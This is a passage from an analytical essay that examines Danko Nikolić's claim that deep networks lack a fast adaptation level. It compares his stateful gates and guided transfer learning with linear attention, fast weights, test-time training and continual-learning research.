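Nikolić's March 2020 Sapien Labs post, *Raising Robots in AI-Kindergarten*, gives the fullest account of the method. Human teachers respond to robots as they naturally would, without a prepared dataset. Training starts with twitching limbs and turning a camera towards light, and works up to skills such as drawing. Thousands or even millions of robots learn from as many teachers, then meet in a virtual playroom to exchange what they have learned. The system alternates between developing individual robots and revising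 their "genes", the rules by which they learn. Robots also have two kinds of dream, inventing events to help themselves develop and whole lives to improve the genes.

Nikolić presented the idea at several events, including a TEDx talk at the European Space Agency. ESA's *Intelligence for robots* introduces it as a way to help robots on Mars cope without human operators. In the abstract of a May 2015 talk, *To create a strong AI, we'll have to create a gigantic AI-kindergarten*, Nikolić (2015) promised a "knowledge transfer theorem" to show that machines can extract the knowledge in human genes from human behaviour, because behaviour reflects that knowledge. Nikolić's project page lists the theory of this transfer as "upcoming" and a patent as pending.

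The missing theorem matters because it is hard to infer learning rules from behaviour. Many different rules can produce the same behaviour, and an adult's behaviour reflects schooling and culture as well as genes. The method also assumes that an individual's development closely follows the evolution of its species, and biologists have long rejected the strong form of that claim. AI-Kindergarten is still a research programme, and no machine is reported to have gone through it.

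### Guided Transfer Learning

In the interview, Nikolić lists four levels for an AI-Kindergarten system: the network, fast gates, a learning mechanism, and a mechanism that adjusts the learning. His company has built something for the fourth level. *Guided Transfer Learning* (Nikolić et al., 2023) gives every weight a guide value, which determines how far that weight may change when the network learns a new task.

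Engineers first train the network on a large general dataset. They then make copies, called scouts, and train each on a different, easy problem. For each weight *w*, they average the squared change across the *N* scouts:

m = (1/N) × Σ(initial w − final w)².

The guide values are these averages rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When the main network learns its new task, the program multiplies each weight's changes by its guide value. A weight with a guide value of 0.01 barely changes, while one at 0.56 changes at about half the normal rate. The idea is that weights that were important in the scouts will probably be important again, and that limiting changes to the others keeps the network from memorising chance patterns in a small dataset.

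The first test used handwritten characters, with one training example of each. A student's blog post, *Guided Transfer Learning and Learning How to Learn*, reports that the guided network reached about 25 percent accuracy, well above the result of ordinary pre-training. The student then ran a smaller experiment with 100 characters, where guessing would be right 1 percent of the time. A network pre-trained on 1,000 images of digits scored 16 percent, and adding guide values raised this to 20 percent. Ordinary pre-training on all 60,000 images gave 21 percent. Guidance thus closed most of the accuracy gap between the smaller and larger datasets, although all the scores were low.

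Li, Nikolić and colleagues (2023) ran a harder test in *Using Guided Transfer Learning to Predispose AI Agent to Learn Efficiently*. They wanted a network to tell from gene activity in a mouse's muscle whether the mouse had been in space. They pre-trained it on a public collection of mouse samples, sorted the samples into 30 clusters, and trained each scout to tell two clusters apart. The network then learned the real task from six mice that had flown and six that had stayed on the ground. The researchers used a second set of 12 samples to choose the training settings and a third set to test the result. All three sets came from the same NASA mission, but each from a different muscle.

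On the test set, a network without pre-training scored 50 percent, the level of chance. Ordinary pre-training and the guided method both scored 83 percent, or 10 mice out of 12. On the second set, which the researchers had used to tune the networks, the guided network's best score was 100 percent, against 91 percent with ordinary pre-training, but the difference is a single mouse. The guided network also held its best score for more than three times as long during training. The study shows a clear benefit from pre-training but no measurable benefit from guidance on new data. Li and colleagues suggest that a larger test set or a harder task might reveal a benefit from guidance.

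Even a strong result would not have tested Nikolić's main thesis. Guide values affect how weights change during training and have no role once training stops. The method adds a level below learning, while anapoiesis belongs between learning and behaviour. One could count three traverses in a guided network (scouting, learning and responding), but nothing in it rewires within a second. Adding a level is therefore not enough, because its position and speed also matter.

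### Stateful gates

The proposed fast level consists of stateful gates, Nikolić's artificial counterpart to the receptors and channels. A stateful gate opens or closes a path and keeps its setting while further input arrives. The supplement to Nikolić's 2022 paper illustrates the principle with the parity problem, which is to determine whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. If a circuit with a gate receives the digits one at a time, each 1 flips the gate and each 0 leaves it unchanged, so the final setting gives the answer for a string of any length. A network that receives all the digits at once and has no memory needs more parts as the string grows.

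According to the supplement, however, a recurrent network can learn the task quickly, even by guessing its weights at random. One remembered bit is enough to compute parity, and that bit can be a pattern of recurrent activity just as well as the setting of a gate.

Artificial Intelligence Meetup Frankfurt's announcement of *Special AI Meetup on Gating*, an event Nikolić hosted, describes gating as "designed to replace deep learning" and promises smaller models that learn from little data and gain new knowledge without losing the old. In November 2024, Nikolić wrote that the demonstration code he had released performed logical operations but did not learn. He worked out himself which state each gate should take and what should trigger it, which he compared to writing machine code. He was preparing to compare gated and ordinary networks on logical problems of increasing difficulty, but did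 not expect results on complex real-life problems soon. Gated networks would have to learn cumulatively, from simple things to harder ones. This would require new software to divide tasks into steps, track progress, and add neurons and gates when a network got stuck, which is what he now means by an AI-Kindergarten.

In the interview, Nikolić says he expects rapid progress and is writing a book on stateful gating, but he does not report a gated network that learns. Hand-set gates might show that a small model can solve certain problems, but they cannot show that it learns from little data or avoids forgetting. They also fail the standard he applied to the card-sorting networks, because Nikolić, as the programmer, supplies the missing adaptation.

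## Whether today's deep networks still lack fast adaptation

In 2017, the year of Nikolić's article, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Its weights normally stay frozen while people use it, so it seems to be the kind of machine he argued cannot match biological intelligence. In the interview *On AI, Brain, and Mind Research*, Nikolić still counts only two levels in current AI. Yet a frozen transformer can pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, which researchers call in-context learning. It does this through attention, which works much like a set of temporary connections that the network computes from its input.

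### Connections computed from the input

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, an attention layer uses its trained weights to compute three lists of numbers: a key k, a value v and a query q. The key is an address, the value is what the layer stores there, and the query is an address to look up. In linear attention, the simplest version, the layer keeps a matrix W and updates it at every token t:

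W_t = W_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ, output = W_t q_t.

If W starts at zero and the first token stores 3 under the key (1, 0), W becomes 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0). The second token stores 5 under the key (0, 1), which adds (0, 5) and gives (3, 5). The query (0, 1) then returns 3 × 0 + 5 × 1 = 5. The two numbers in W act as connection strengths, and the layer set them from its input without changing any trained weight.

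This rule is bad at corrections. If a later token stores 7 under (0, 1), W becomes (3, 12) and the query returns 12. The delta rule first looks up what is already there and adds only the difference:

W_t = W_(t−1) + β_t (v_t − W_(t−1) k_t) k_tᵀ.

The difference is 7 − 5 = 2, so with β = 1, W becomes (3, 7). The layer also computes β from the input, so the strength of the write depends on the input.

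In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) show that linear attention is equivalent to a design from the early 1990s, in which a slow network learns to program the "fast weights" of another network. In *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, Irie and Gershman (2025) compare fast weights to rapid changes in synapses. They suggest that the slow network may correspond to molecular machinery rather than neurons, which is close to Nikolić's idea about receptors.

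The equivalence is exact only for linear attention. Standard attention stores each key and value separately and uses a function called softmax to give the most weight to the keys that best match the query. Linear attention long performed worse, but delta-rule layers now make up most of the layers in some leading models. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka counts 69 of them among the 93 layers of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. The November update, K3.1 Pro, keeps all 69. The largest Qwen3.5 model that Raschka describes in *Gated Attention* has 45 delta-rule layers and 15 standard attention layers.

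### Context as an implicit change of weights

After each attention layer, a transformer has a small network called an MLP, whose trained weights hold much of the model's general knowledge. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that the two together give the same output with some context as they would without it if one of the MLP's weight matrices were different. Take a single weight of 2, and let attention send it 3 without the context and 4.5 with it. The output rises from 6 to 9, exactly as if the input had stayed at 3 and the weight had become 3. For a full matrix W, if a is attention's output without the context and δ is the shift that the context causes, the change is

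ΔW = (Wδ) aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Dherin and colleagues call this update implicit because the computer never carries it out. The same algebra would apply to any machine that shifts a signal before multiplying it by a weight, so the theorem does not show that a transformer rewires itself. The update also differs from token to token, whereas Nikolić's gates hold a setting while new input arrives. Linear attention is better evidence because the layer computes W, keeps it and uses it again. *Learning without training* tests the theory on transformers that learn linear functions from examples. A follow-up, *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025), also uses linear regression and leaves language models to later work.

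### Is attention a separate level?

Under Nikolić's test, a level must detect a need to act, adjust a level above it that can then run by itself for a while, and get feedback from the environment that suits its own job. A delta-rule layer arguably passes. It detects a need to act through the error signal v − Wk. If 5 is already stored, storing 5 again changes nothing, but storing 7 triggers a correction. W can then answer many queries without further updates. Irie and Gershman point out that a model predicting the next token also soon receives the right answer, because that token is its next input.

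They also describe a construction by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues in which frozen weights make linear attention carry out a step of gradient descent. Each example in the input adds to W the product of a prediction error and the example, the same update a training program would compute. Nikolić's objection to Hebbian learning, that a fixed rule cannot replace itself, has less force here because training determines what the layer writes, where, and how strongly. Training shapes the frozen weights, the frozen weights shape W, and W shapes the output, which makes three traverses, or two once training has stopped.

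The opposing answer is that W is only activity, because the layer does the same arithmetic at every token and W is another set of numbers that changes as the network runs. On this view, a transformer is T2 during training and T1 afterwards. On his website, Nikolić adds that a thought must interact with the environment while it unfolds, whereas machines turn inputs into symbols and "juggle the symbols internally". This requirement would exclude a model that works out its whole answer in one go, but not an agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again.

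Counting W as activity has a price, because the same reasoning applies to the brain. Let x be a brain's electrical activity, g the state of its gates and s the input from the senses. Once slow learning stops, fixed rules govern both x and g:

dx/dt = f(x, g, s), dg/dt = h(x, g, s).

The gates change more slowly than the voltages, but g is still a state variable in a system whose rules no longer change. W shares two properties that Nikolić might cite to set gates apart: it alters how later signals travel, because it multiplies every later query, and it keeps what a token wrote until that decays or later tokens overwrite it. By a consistent standard, then, either both the brain and the transformer have the middle level or neither does. If both do, today's networks already have what Nikolić says they lack. If neither does, his gates give the brain nothing that a fixed system could not have in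 principle. He can still argue that the brain adapts with fewer parts, less data or less energy.

Nikolić's gates would save resources by keeping most of the network closed at any moment. Kimi K3 similarly uses a mixture of experts, in which a small router sends each token through a few of many subnetworks. But the router makes a new selection for every token, so its selections are not sturdy in Nikolić's sense.

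### Models whose weights change in use

Some recent models change their trained weights as they read, a method called test-time training. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, apply it to the last matrix of each MLP they adapt. The model processes a chunk of text with the current matrix, updates the matrix and goes on to the next chunk. Chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens worked best. The update is

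W_i = W_(i−1) + η V_iᵀ Z_i,

where Z holds the MLP's internal signals for the chunk, V holds information about the tokens that follow each of them, and η sets the size of the step. After some further training, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters did better with this method on tasks with up to 128,000 tokens of context.

The formula is a sum of products of values and keys, like the rule for linear attention. The main difference is that W starts at zero in linear attention, while here it starts at its trained values. It would be odd to call one rewiring and the other mere activity.

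*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) uses the training phase to prepare the weights for learning during use. The resulting models, with 3 billion parameters, gained as much from longer contexts as transformers with full attention did, and ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. In *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026), models with up to 1.3 billion parameters learned in a similar way. With over 90 percent accuracy, they could find a passkey hidden in a text eight times as long as those they had trained on. These models are small by current standards, but they are deep networks trained by gradient descent, and their connections change while they run.

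### The price of doubling intelligence

By 2022, Nikolić was resting his case on efficiency. In the paper that proposes receptors as the brain's gates, Nikolić writes the cost of intelligence as

r = i^a,

where r is the resources a network needs, i its intelligence and a an exponent. He takes a ≈ 9 for computer vision from one 2020 study and a ≈ 13 for language from another. Doubling intelligence then multiplies the cost by 2^9 = 512 or 2^13 = 8,192. He holds that a brain's costs grow only in proportion to what it learns (a ≈ 1), and hardly at all when it recombines what it knows (a ≈ 0).

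The figure for language depends on defining intelligence as 1/loss. Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. At a loss of 2, the typical probability is e^−2, or about 14 percent. Halving the loss to 1 raises it to about 37 percent and, under Nikolić's formula, doubles the model's intelligence. But nobody can predict text perfectly. If the unpredictable part of the loss were 1.2, even an ideal reader could not reach 1.

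The exponent also depends on the choice of scale. If we defined intelligence as (1/loss)^13, resources would grow in proportion to it and a would be 1, although the models would be the same. The vision figure is more meaningful, because users would notice if the number of mistakes halved. Nikolić is right that such gains take a lot of resources.

His comparison with animals is weaker. He says a human brain is 200 times the size of a mouse's, and with a = 9, making a network 200 times larger would make it only 1.8 times as intelligent. By weight the ratio is nearer 3,000, which would still make the network only 2.4 times as intelligent. Nikolić thinks it is more realistic to put humans at 1,000 times the intelligence of mice, a gap that would take a network 10^27 times the resources to close, or 10^39 with the language exponent. But the factor of 1,000 is a guess, and nobody has measured a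 mouse on either scale.

He also compares the roughly 1,000 objects that a vision system can recognise with the 10^48 situations that a person can supposedly perceive. The larger number contains errors, and he also counts single objects for the machine but combinations for the person. A network that recognises 1,000 objects one at a time can already distinguish 10^9 arrangements of three.

Recombination matters more to Nikolić's case than these numbers do. One of his examples is an astronaut who pumps up the tyres of a space bicycle with an oxygen tank. People understand this scene at once, although they have never come across it before. Current language models can also explain such a sentence without new training. By his own measure, this is recombination that requires almost no extra resources.

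The resources needed to reach a given level of performance can also fall. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports Moonshot's statement that new layers, data and training methods made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. Ten successive improvements of that size would more than offset a factor of 8,192, but they would not make the curve flatter, and there is no guarantee that ten will happen.

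In the interview, Nikolić complains of a "Brute Force Zeitgeist" and doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic can ever be sustainably profitable. This doubt is about the cost of intelligence, not about whether deep networks can achieve it.

### The XOR argument

In the supplement to the 2022 paper, Nikolić suggests why deep networks' resource demands grow so steeply. He trained small networks on parity problems of 2 to 10 bits. Parity extends XOR, or "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true, to longer strings. For each length, he started with a tiny network and added one neuron to each layer until training succeeded, then repeated the process until he had ten successes. The network size needed grew exponentially with the number of bits. It also grew exponentially for AND, though more slowly, and only linearly for OR. He proposes that real tasks mix all three and that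 this mixture produces the power laws.

Parity is unusually hard to learn because knowing nine of ten bits reveals nothing about the answer. Everyday either-or choices rarely depend on ten conditions in this way. Nikolić's illustration of a power law also combines only AND and OR, leaving out XOR, the operation his argument is about. As he says, the difficulty is in learning, since a network without recurrence can compute parity with a number of parts that grows only linearly with the number of bits.

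A fast-weight layer avoids even that growth. Its memory can hold a single number S, which starts at 1 and which the layer multiplies by 1 − β at each digit. If the layer sets β = 2 for a 1 and β = 0 for a 0, every 1 flips the sign of S. The string 1, 0, 1, 1 takes S through −1, −1, 1 and −1, and the final minus sign means the string has an odd number of 1s. This works for a string of any length, as Nikolić's stateful gate does.

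β usually ranges only from 0 to 1, so S can shrink but never flip. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) widens this range in the kind of layer that Kimi K3 uses and also lets the layer's decay factors go negative. One such layer can then track how four objects have been shuffled, which is harder than parity. But in ordinary language modelling, with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training text, the new version did about as well as the old one. If difficulty with XOR were the reason language models need so many resources, one might expect a layer that handles XOR so easily to help more.

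### Unfamiliar puzzles and new proofs

Nikolić (2021) says in the abstract of his talk *Artificial neural networks do not adequately mimic whatever is going on* that minds work in seven ways "diametrically opposite" to deep learning, but he does not list them there. The interview gives more specific examples of what living brains still do better, including abstraction and adapting to truly novel situations.

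ARC-AGI-1 tests how well a model copes with novelty. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In December 2024 the test's organisers, ARC Prize, reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had scored about 5 percent. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, so slow learning accounts for part of the rise, but the model still had to find each new rule during the test. The extra computation used to gain the last 12 points also supports Nikolić's complaint about brute force.

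Abstraction also no longer looks like a safe example of what deep networks cannot do. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new and required full proofs, so the models could not have answered them using a stored template for each problem. In his original calculation, Nikolić assumed that a fixed network has only templates to work with.

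These results are consistent with either counting attention as a level or not counting it. If it counts, machines with fast adaptation are doing well, as Nikolić's theory would predict. If it does not, machines with two levels are doing things he thought required three.

### Data, energy and lasting memory

Nikolić's argument is stronger on data. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on little text, estimate that a child has heard fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. The 3-billion-parameter models in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, which are small research models, trained on 164 billion tokens, more than a thousand times as much. Irie and Gershman suggest comparing training with evolution, and learning in context with what an animal learns in its lifetime. That comparison makes the gap count less against the networks, but it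 doesn't reduce the amount of training they need.

The brain also runs on about 20 watts, while a single H100, a chip widely used for AI, can draw 700 watts. A fair comparison would measure the energy used per completed task, since one chip can serve many users and may work much faster than a person. Training the network also takes a lot of energy, and brains do not go through the same kind of training.

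The clearest gap is in continual learning, the ability to keep learning without losing earlier knowledge. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues write in *Nested Learning* (2025) that language models are largely static after release and adapt only through in-context learning. Attempts to fix this have needed a lot of computation or external components, generalised poorly, or risked catastrophic forgetting. Feng and colleagues also call training a model and then freezing it a fundamental limitation.

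Changing weights during use is not enough to close this gap. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) distinguishes computation that improves one answer but leaves the system unchanged from learning that stores a change and affects later behaviour. A model that adapts to a document and then resets has a fast level of adaptation but gains no lasting knowledge.

Behrouz and colleagues compare language models to patients with H.M.'s kind of amnesia. On Nikolić's account, such a patient has lost the slow traverse but kept the fast one. If attention counts as fast adaptation, a released language model has the same problem. It can use the text in its context and what it learned in training, but it never adds anything from the context to its long-term knowledge.

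*Nested Learning* ranks the parts of a model by how often they change. In a transformer, attention changes with every token, and the MLP weights never change after training. Behrouz and colleagues add memories that update at several speeds between these two, so that knowledge can pass from faster parts to slower ones. Their model, HOPE, gave promising results on tests such as learning a new language and adding new categories. Like Nikolić, they want more levels between fixed weights and short-lived activity. But the levels they add are slower than attention, while the level Nikolić says is missing works within a second.
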